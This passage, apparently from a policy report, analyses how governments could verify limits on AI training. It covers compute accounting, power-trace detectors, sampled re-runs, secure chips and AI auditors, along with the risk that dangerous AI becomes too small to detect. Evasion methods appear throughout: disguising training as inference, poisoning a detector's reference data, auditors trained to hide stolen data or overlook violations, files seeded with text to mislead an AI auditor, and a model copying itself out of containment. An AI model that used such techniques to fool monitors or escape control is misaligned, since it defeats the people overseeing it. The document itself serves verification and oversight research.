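The oversight board expected the telephone programme to discourage lawful activity as well as crime. Medine explained that a journalist's source or a member of a controversial organisation might stop calling if the government kept a record of every call. *Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, later looked for such an effect in traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell by about 20% after the Snowden leaks, even though reading an encyclopaedia is legal and the readers had no particular reason to think anyone was watching them. The study can't rule out every other cause, but the fall is large enough to take seriously.

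People tell chatbots things that they would not look up in an encyclopaedia, so monitoring chatbot users could discourage much more than monitoring encyclopaedia readers. A survivor of abuse might not describe a violent partner, and a novelist might drop a plot. The draft treaty's monitoring of researchers would also strongly discourage research, partly on purpose, since the treaty bans some research outright. Scientists in neighbouring fields might avoid even permitted work that is close to the banned research, for fear of being investigated.

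Developers' staff could become more guarded too. If every internal warning might end up with a regulator, some managers would discourage people from writing warnings down. The AI Incident Reporting Act's promise not to use most reports against the developer partly addresses this. A chip register should have very little effect on speech.

Howard points out that anyone can retrain a model with published weights for any purpose. Its developer could therefore never guarantee its safety, even if it was identical to a closed model that a regulator had approved. A law that required this guarantee would in effect ban publishing weights, which would prevent much of the work that universities and small companies do on models they can examine themselves.

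He thinks publication makes people safer overall, because most people are not malicious and far more experts could look for threats and fix weaknesses. This has often worked for software, where users can install a fix within days. It would work less well for a model that helped someone make a pathogen, since a vaccine takes months and nobody can recall published weights. The objection to banning publication is therefore strong for most models and weaker for the few that could help with a biological attack, but a regulator would need good tests to tell them apart.

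### Narrow scope and the next disaster

Defenders of monitoring reply that most of their proposals would not monitor the public. A chip register would track hardware, and company supervision would cover perhaps ten firms. There would be far less information to misuse and far fewer people to intimidate than under the telephone programme, which covered most of a country. This reply is convincing on chilling effects and fairly good on function creep. It does not answer the argument about power, because whoever controlled those firms could control the most important technology in the world.

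Supporters of monitoring can also argue that a disaster would bring harsher controls if no oversight existed beforehand. The NSA's telephone programme supports this. It began on presidential orders within months of the 2001 attacks, with no public debate, and stayed secret for more than a decade. But the bank-reporting law was already 31 years old when Congress expanded it in autumn 2001. Existing oversight doesn't prevent an overreaction, and it can give officials something to expand.

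If an AI system caused a catastrophe, existing oversight might still make the reaction more precise. Investigators with good records could identify the developer and the practice at fault, whereas a government without records would have reason to suspect every developer and restrict them all. This is a much stronger argument for monitoring companies, whose logs would hold the evidence, than for watching the public.

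Whether monitors could keep leaving the public alone depends partly on the technology. Howard quotes Yo Shavit, who proposed ways to monitor AI chips but ruled out policing people's personal computers as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard replies that this would be necessary, because people could train a large model by linking their own machines over the internet. If Howard is right, a government would eventually have to choose between giving up effective control of AI training and extending that control into people's homes.

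## Whether AI work can be checked without exposing secrets

Counting a rival's chips reveals little that the rival wants to keep secret. Checking what the chips compute is more sensitive, because the best evidence is the weights, training data and code that AI companies guard most closely. Ideally, an inspector would learn whether the owner followed a rule and nothing else. The inspector may also work for the government that the owner most wants to keep out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that in some futures this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

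Arms inspectors once solved a small version of this problem. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the instrument that distinguished the two by measuring neutrons from their warheads. They point out that nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting a harmful AI system. Most proposals therefore check something simpler, such as how much computation went into training.

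### One cluster and one rule

Suppose an agreement forbids training any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company has declared a cluster of 10,000 H100s and says that for the past 90 days it has used them only to answer customers' requests. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips could have performed at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. A forbidden run would have needed at least 13% of that. If inspectors can account for more than 87% of the cluster's capacity, the company can't have completed such a run there in those 90 days.

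Researchers call this compute accounting. Inspectors would have to add up unexplained computing time across quarters and across clusters, because a cheat could spread a run over several quarters or split it between sites.

Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways a company could hide training on a known cluster. It could describe the training as something else or leave it out of its records. A method that catches false records may miss work that nobody recorded, so inspectors need a way to detect each.

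### Cameras, cables and electricity

Cameras pointed at the server racks can show that nobody has added chips, removed them or changed the wiring. They reveal the layout of the building but not what the chips compute. Inspectors could install these cameras with existing technology if the owner gave them access.

In the example, inspecting the wiring could be almost sufficient to check compliance with the limit. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to the weights, which usually requires very fast connections, whereas a text reply to a customer is small enough to send over a slow one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes dividing a cluster into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and only slow links leading out. A pod of 128 H100s running at full speed for 90 days performs about 10²⁴ operations,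 so it would need about two and a half years to reach the limit of 10²⁵. Inspectors would examine cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

The scheme fails if the pods can train together over the slow links. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the methods are improving. The limits would also hinder lawful services that send images or video.

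Inspectors could use electricity consumption to check the total amount of work. By the estimate given earlier, 10,000 H100s draw about 13 megawatts. If the declared requests should have needed only 8, inspectors would ask what used the other 5. But this requires working out how much power the declared work should need, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. An owner could also declare an inefficient method and secretly use a better one, leaving spare capacity for training.

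Finer electrical measurements can show what kind of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers recorded 930 five-second traces of one Nvidia H200's power use while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. A classifier separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the weights.

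The researchers tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A strengthened detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, even though it had no prior examples of the disguise being tested. The most effective disguise used low-rank adaptation, a light form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights. This disguise is a bigger problem for a rule against any retraining than for the example, because a 10²⁵ FLOP run is much harder to disguise as light adjustments.

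A detailed power recording could also give away secrets. Ansari notes that attackers can use power measurements to extract information from protected chips, so an inspector's probe could also be used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet a simple, open design for the sensors, keep them off the internet, and analyse the recordings on computers that both trust.

### What chips record about themselves

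Chips already keep some of these records. An H100 has counters for operations, memory use, traffic and power, and reading them reveals no weights or code. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests whether counters that are always available and use no computing time can reveal training. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that this approach identified training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip.

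Checking is difficult because the owner controls the chips. Detection fell to 43% when the operator used a disguise designed with knowledge of the detector. An owner could instead supply false readings or replay old ones. Ansari considers existing counters the weakest form of on-chip metering against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering.

Tamper-resistant meters would be much more useful. Ansari describes one design in which 10,000 small security blocks would stop an H100 chip when it had used up a permitted amount of computation. The blocks would take up less than 1% of the chip's area. Nobody has built a working prototype for this purpose. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

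### Running a sample again

Inspectors can check the company's records without reading them by having a computer repeat some of the work:

1. The company divides its records into segments and gives the inspectors a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data.
2. The inspectors then choose segments at random.
3. The company loads the code, weights and data for those segments into a small, sealed cluster.
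4. The sealed cluster repeats the work and reports only whether the results match.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors supply and guard the machines in the sealed cluster, so the company can't rig them, and that the company control what leaves the room. Three hundred pass-or-fail answers contain at most 300 bits of information, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion bits. Even a test designed to steal secrets could therefore extract very little, provided nobody found another way to get data out.

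The sample can be surprisingly small. If a fraction *p* of the segments is false and inspectors re-run *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1% of segments are false and 300 randomly chosen segments are re-run, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This chance is almost the same whether the cluster has completed a hundred thousand segments or a billion, as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

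In the example, a company that hid a forbidden run in its records would have to falsify at least 13% of them, and 22 re-runs would give the same 95% chance of catching it. The larger sample of 300 re-runs matters if the company spreads the run over 13 clusters of this size and falsifies 1% of the records at each. If it spread the run over 130 clusters and falsified 0.1% of the records at each, 300 re-runs at one cluster would catch it only 26% of the time. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that finding falsification on that scale with 96% confidence takes 3,200 checks.

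These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false segment. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might fabricate convincing records of work that never took place, so inspectors would need further tests. If half the fakes passed, the 95% would fall to 78%. Honest work can also fail a re-run, because AI chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice. If one honest segment in a thousand failed, an inspection of 300 would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Inspectors would have to investigate a mismatch before accusing anyone.

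Re-running also can't find work that the company left out. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway to make omissions harder. It would sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world, compute a hash of all the traffic, and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The company could read the inspectors' line to confirm that it carried only hashes. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the company to provide the matching data for a check in a sealed facility.

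The gateway would also change the timing of messages and rewrite spare fields in them, since a company could hide information in either. This would make it hard to get the results of secret training out unnoticed, though it would not directly stop the training. The design depends on guards and cameras to ensure there is no other connection. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet built one.

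### Hardware that vouches for its work

Another approach is for the AI chip itself to produce the evidence. Some chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which runs a program in a protected area that even the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to inspect or alter. The chip starts only with approved system software. When the program finishes, the chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a certificate identifying the program and the data it ran on.

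The company in the example could hand over certificates covering the 90 days. Inspectors would check the signatures, look for gaps and add up the training, learning only what the certificates state. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They say the UK AI Security Institute has already used such technology to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

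That pilot involved willing partners. A government that wanted to cheat could take its chips apart in a laboratory, and current protections would probably not withstand this. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing and related technologies. Manufacturers often can't fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

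According to Ansari, the protected mode on Nvidia's chips also did not yet support work spread over several chips, whereas frontier training uses thousands. One alternative is to put a separate guard processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if someone forces it open. Both countries would then need to trust a much simpler device, but they would still have to agree on its design and check that every copy matched it.

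A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It would avoid much of the need to trust hardware. The company could prove that a certain number of training steps, on data with a given hash, produced weights with another hash. Inspectors could check the proof on their own computers without seeing the data or the weights.

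Producing such proofs takes too much computing at this scale, according to work by Yo Shavit that Ansari cites. If, for illustration, a proof took 100 times as much computing as the original work, the cluster would need about 25 years to prove what it had done in 90 days. Even a proof that took little computing would cover only the computation the company declared, so it would not show that the chips had done nothing else.

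### Checking that only approved work ran

A power classifier has to detect training however it is disguised. In November 2026, Kimpson instead tested a detector that learns what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. He recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it answered requests, processed prompts or sat idle, and fitted the detector to those recordings alone.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden by five kinds of evasion. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

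On 10,000 chips, that rate would mean more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably. The problem may be manageable, because a large training run would probably set off alarms on thousands of chips at about the same time. Inspectors looking for large runs could therefore ignore isolated alarms.

The reference recordings are a more serious weakness. If inspectors forget to record a permitted activity, they soon notice, because the detector raises constant alarms when it occurs. But a company that secretly trains a model during the recording can make the detector treat training as permitted. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level. The detector then completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. Running some training openly as a test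 did not expose the fault, because the detector still caught the open training.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could review the code while they make the recordings, so that the company wouldn't have to reveal it later. The company would still have to reveal some code, at least briefly.

Kimpson's trial used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. He did not test whether a cheat could fool the detector by tailoring the disguise to it. The method recognises types of work, not particular models. Two models of the same size and design would probably draw very similar current, so a company might replace the approved model with a retrained version without being detected. To check which model answered a customer, inspectors could run the logged request through the approved weights in a sealed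 cluster and compare the answers.

### Automated auditors

An AI system could do some of this checking by reading all the records inside a sealed cluster and reporting only violations. A fixed test can add up the operations in each declared run, but an AI auditor might also notice that a dozen runs, each below the limit, were stages in training a single model. It could read far more than a team of people could, and the owner could delete its memory afterwards.

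Barnett and colleagues gave automated auditors their lowest grade for readiness in 2025. Current AI systems can read code, but both governments would have to trust the same auditor. Whoever built it could have trained it to overlook certain violations or to hide stolen information in the wording of its reports. The company being audited could also plant text in its files to mislead the auditor. Restricting the auditor to a fixed set of answers would limit leaks but would not ensure that its answers were correct.

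An auditor's accusation without evidence would also be hard to act on, because the company would deny it and nobody could settle the dispute. Releasing the evidence might reveal the secrets the arrangement was meant to protect. Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous findings in stages. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, then investigate the finding, and demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown only if doubts remained. An auditor could start this process by identifying a suspicious segment without publishing its contents.

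### Three assessments of readiness

According to the two older assessments and Ansari's from April 2026, people can already inspect buildings, but the methods that would reveal the most about the computation still need development.

| Method | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Baker and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by people | Inspectors could start almost at once, if admitted | Whistleblower schemes and interviews need little preparation | Inspections are possible now |
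| Power measurement | Easy to fool, unless inspectors have had temporary access to code | Needs better sensors and better estimates of normal use | Possible now for rough totals; identifying AI work needs more engineering |
| Re-running samples | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, "a tall order" | Needs sealed clusters and tests for fabricated records | Needs research and development |
| Protected AI chips | Basic versions soon, perhaps not secure against states | Current chips are probably too easy to hack | Needs research and development |
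| Separate guard processors | One version could be ready to fit in under two years | Could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware | Needs research; high security could take several years |

They disagree most clearly about limits on the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes these limits as among the most effective options if governments need verification soon. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative, but considers external limits on cluster size achievable in the near term. He also cites a warning that better distributed training methods are making such limits less useful. The earlier paper acknowledges this risk too, so they disagree mostly about how quickly those methods will improve.

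Some of the other differences arise because the papers assume different opponents. Ansari says software that recognises types of work could be deployed now, but only where the owner cooperates, and that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. The two older papers assume that a government is trying to cheat. The trials later in 2026 filled part of the gap in testing. They make power measurement look more promising than it did in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but they don't show that it works on a whole cluster when a state is trying to cheat.

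Baker and colleagues are the most hopeful about the long run. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to evade all six. But they expect that the technical layers can be evaded until there is substantial progress. They also don't know how well the human layers would work, since those depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

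Ansari is more worried about time. The estimates he cites for developing meters and fitting them to enough chips add up to five and a half to eight years. During those years, chip manufacturing may spread to more firms and countries, making it harder to get the meters into every chip. He argues that governments should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like nuclear inspectors' seals, rather than wait for hardware that nobody can tamper with.

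In the meantime, the chips can be switched off, which is the draft treaty's fallback. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this keeps declared chips under control even if every subtler check fails. Of the eight proposals for international agreements they compared, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include re-running declared work. Shutting down the cluster in the example would prevent a forbidden run, but it would also cut off the company's customers. Better verification would mainly help by letting lawful work continue.

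### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China both have a reason to want a way to check each other's AI work. When an interviewer asked Vice-President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know whether it would be wise, because China might not pause as well. Cankaya and colleagues quote his answer as an example of the doubt that verification is meant to remove. Rivals have exchanged very sensitive information before. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

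Each government also has reasons to refuse. American developers are generally thought to be ahead, so they would lose more if an inspection leaked their methods, while China would lose more from an agreement that froze the two countries' relative positions. Beijing would have little reason to trust a certificate signed with a key that an American company put into the chip, and Washington would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip. Either might suspect that a sensor or guard processor had been secretly built for spying or sabotage. Checks that use separate, jointly vetted devices are therefore more plausible between these two countries than checks that rely on the AI chips themselves.

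A power to disable chips would be even harder for states to accept. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets a foreign authority switch off their hardware. A treaty could be limited to detecting violations, as most of the methods here are, but the other side would then have to rely on sanctions or other pressure to respond to them.

The two governments have started talking, but they have not discussed any of this in public. At the White House in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the dialogue would continue by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping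 humans in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

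Nothing Bessent described would let either country check the other's claims. An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report, and an exchange of testing methods doesn't show whether anyone has used them. Neither government seems ready to accept limits on training that would need checking. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

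Such talks may still be a necessary first step. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control on AI, partly because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without setting limits. Nuclear arms control is itself in trouble, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

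*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that another way to begin is for the United States to test verification methods while enforcing its export controls, then use the successful ones in later agreements. This would provide practical experience without waiting for a treaty. But China might be slow to accept a method as neutral if the United States had developed it to keep chips away from China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips remotely, and the Chinese government objected.

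A joint trial on a small cluster running a published model would avoid much of this suspicion. Neither country would risk exposing secret weights, and each could try to cheat while the other tried to detect it. If the methods failed, both countries would learn this before relying on them in a treaty.

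## Whether dangerous AI will stay large enough to see

Inspectors can check a cluster's work only if they know the cluster exists. Sceptics of monitoring doubt that governments will always be able to find the clusters that matter. Training a leading model now takes a building full of chips, which a satellite can find, but the computing needed for any given ability keeps falling. If a few hundred chips were enough to train a dangerous model, a government could watch every large data centre and still miss it. Ansari thinks the strongest form of this argument is that training spread over many sites could, within a decade, erode governments' ability to detect frontier training.

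### From 29,000 chips to 290

In a real training run, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, would therefore take about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. They would draw about 38 megawatts, well above the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty, would take about 290 H100s over the same period. They would draw about 0.4 megawatts and cost roughly $9 million at $30,000 each.

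If better algorithms and training data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, a hundredfold fall takes this many years:

log 100 ÷ log *g*

The computation needed for a given ability would fall a hundredfold in 4.2 years if it fell threefold each year, in 2.6 years if it fell sixfold and in 1.7 years if it fell sixteenfold. Chips are also improving, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a given ability a hundredfold in 3.4 years.

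These estimates assume that training a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP today, but nobody knows the real figure. If it would take 10²⁸, the requirement would take twice as long to fall to 10²⁴, or 8.4 years at the slowest of the three rates and 3.3 years at the fastest.

### Why the estimates disagree

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI got the sixfold rate by comparing models' scores on many tests with the compute used to train them. The sixteenfold rate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wrote the draft treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the least training compute used to reach each level of ability, and measures how quickly that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average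 was nearly sixtyfold.

These studies partly measure different things. MIRI's figure includes post-training and shows how little compute latecomers need to match an existing model, so it is the rate that matters most for the spread of a dangerous ability. Latecomers have an advantage because they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A small cluster that depends on distillation therefore needs a large cluster to have trained that model first.

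The data are also poor. Companies often don't publish their training compute, and only a few models reach each level of ability. In MIRI's analysis, the compute needed to reach a given level fell twofold a year at one level and about 30,000-fold at another. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable, but still expected a fall of about thirteenfold over the next year at one level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also produced a wide range of estimates for how fast ability rises with a fixed amount of compute, with the highest 16 times the lowest.

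Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Across the studies that Epoch AI reviewed, plausible rates of progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The reviewer's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Within that 80% range, the hundredfold gap would close in 1.2 to 6.6 years.

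The best evidence that dangerous models won't reach small clusters soon comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Even allowing for improvements they didn't test, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain for small training runs. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as computing grows, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If small developers gained less than a hundredfold in 11 years, closing another hundredfold gap could take them longer than that.

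But "small" in these experiments meant at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of what the 290 chips would do. The finding is therefore more reassuring about home computers than about clusters of that size. Epoch AI calculates that the same research implies a gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, which would close the gap in under six years. That estimate relies on extending the trend far beyond the experiments and largely leaves out gains from better data.

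Any of these rates could change. If AI systems took over AI research, efficiency might improve much faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models when progress would keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. In the model, AI must be quick enough both at taking over research tasks and at increasing the research it does with each chip. Tadepalli measures each by a return on research effort, which must be above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and only 1.07 for efficiency, and progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, which could slow progress.

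Restricting researchers' chips might not prevent dangerous AI from becoming too small to detect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms.

### Training over the internet

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish between a developer training one model across several of its own clusters and a community pooling computers that belong to many people, which are often confused.

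A large company that splits its training across several sites doesn't become much harder to see, because each site is still large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The sites would average more than 800 megawatts each. Epoch expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

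Community training uses much smaller computers and far less compute in total. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models. The compute used by these projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models, so if both trends continued, community projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

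Epoch concludes that community projects to train AI could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to catch the frontier this decade. It expects engineers to cope with slow connections, although it calculates that training across 10,000 separate computers might take six times as much computation. Gathering enough chips is harder. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was the largest of its kind, and at its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

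Decentralized training projects could pass a low legal limit on training compute much sooner. The largest active network that Epoch found had about the computing power of 2,250 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days. Governments can easily learn about these projects because the projects recruit in public, but Ansari points out that no single operator could switch one off.

### More computing after training

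A model can also become more capable without more training if it spends longer on each problem, as OpenAI's o1 does. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below a legal threshold as powerful as models above it. The main obstacle at present is that many techniques for doing this stop helping after a point, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual computing power might waste most of it.

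If reaching a dangerous ability took that much inference, the work would need a large, visible cluster, at least for a while. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running models at a given level of test performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three to four years. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that if monitors identified dangerous inference by the amount of computing alone, any fixed threshold would go out of date, as it does for training.

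### Open models and old chips

People don't have to train a model that they can download. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The real gap may be longer, because *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the difference by almost a factor of two.

In hacking, where the potential for harm is plain, the delay is six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model at hacking. In another Epoch test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

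Some open models run on a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the practical delay may be somewhat longer.

Companies train most of these models in data centres that a government could monitor. Once a company publishes a model's weights, though, the size of the training run no longer limits who can use the model, so a monitor would have to spot the danger before publication.

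Chips already sold are a problem for any register that starts with new ones. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, the world had AI chips equal to nearly 16 million H100s, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of that total. If inspectors could account for 99.9% of it, the missing 0.1% would equal about 16,000 H100s, enough to do more than half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days, or 55 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Even a register this complete would therefore be inadequate for enforcing a 10²⁴ limit, though it would be good enough for a 10²⁶ one.

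### *The Closing Window*

Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the 2025 catalogue of tools for halting AI development, has studied how these pressures combine. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development by the time they wanted to. It takes one scheme for restraint, lists 15 developments that would undermine it, and works out which could cause or worsen others. It gives no dates or probabilities.

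The scheme is essentially the draft treaty, including its restrictions on research. It lets people keep using existing models, because Barnett assumes that none of them is "catastrophically dangerous". He defines that term broadly, to include any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
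|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | States can't track existing chips; states can't track new production | Owners defeat the monitoring |
| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need less training | Training spreads over many sites; restrictions on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; somebody releases one that can run without people | | |
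| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; more countries matter, or war breaks out | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of enforcement aren't credible |

According to Barnett, eight of the other 14 developments could lead directly to somebody training a dangerous model. Some do so through a chain of events. For instance, if states refuse inspection, restrictions on research may fail, allowing algorithms to improve until a dangerous model can be trained within the compute limit.

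Training matters so much to monitoring because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which could fit on 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That is fewer than the 16 H100s the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

Nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and the developer or a thief might have kept one. A model that could find its own computers and copy itself to them would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet, and he doubts that even these would be certain to work.

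Barnett argues that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it, so they should act early. He would have them:

- find the chips that already exist and require tamper-resistant location checks on new ones;
- keep chip production concentrated in few places;
- pay for better ways to check what chips are computing;
- require developers to report their models' abilities;
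- share information with China.

He also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing through the cloud instead.

He considers the burden of these steps small compared with losing the option. That is persuasive for a list of existing chips or for research into verification, but less so for limits on sales, which would make small firms and universities depend on the few companies that own most of the chips. Uncertainty about the point of no return would also have justified acting early in any past year, so it can't show that the present moment is special. The better evidence for urgency is that five of the developments on his list are almost impossible to undo.

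Barnett's conclusions depend on how much certainty a government wants. He says that a government that relied on legal liability or company reports would have less use for comprehensive monitoring of training. The assumption that existing models are safe enough to leave running may also be hard to maintain. Tadepalli notes that AI companies already report faster research from using their own models, and a model that speeds up research enough would meet Barnett's definition of dangerous.

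### Why the largest projects stay visible

Greater efficiency hasn't made the leading developers smaller, because they use the savings to train more capable models. The compute used in frontier training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI planned to expand its site in Abilene, Texas, from 240 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, about as much as one of the world's largest aluminium smelters uses.

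Serving customers also requires these companies to stay large. Suppose 500 million people used a service each day, and each occupied one H100 for one minute. The company would need about 350,000 chips, drawing about 450 megawatts, even if training the model had required none. A model that works for hours on a single task would need many more chips.

The first developer to reach a dangerous ability will probably be a large company whose site is easy to spot. An attacker doesn't need to be first or to serve customers, so it may be able to use a smaller site. A government that monitors the largest sites can learn that a dangerous ability exists, but not who will have it two years later.

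*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that limits on a rival's chips can keep it behind for good at tasks where more ability always helps, as it might in a contest between hackers and defenders. But where a task has a fixed standard, even a developer with a small budget eventually meets it, so the limits only cause a delay. Working out how to make a particular germ would be a task of that kind, though the paper doesn't claim that every dangerous ability works this way.

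### From data centres to homes

The smaller a dangerous project can be, the more people inspectors would have to watch. The table shows how long it would take before smaller clusters could produce a dangerous model, assuming that one needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

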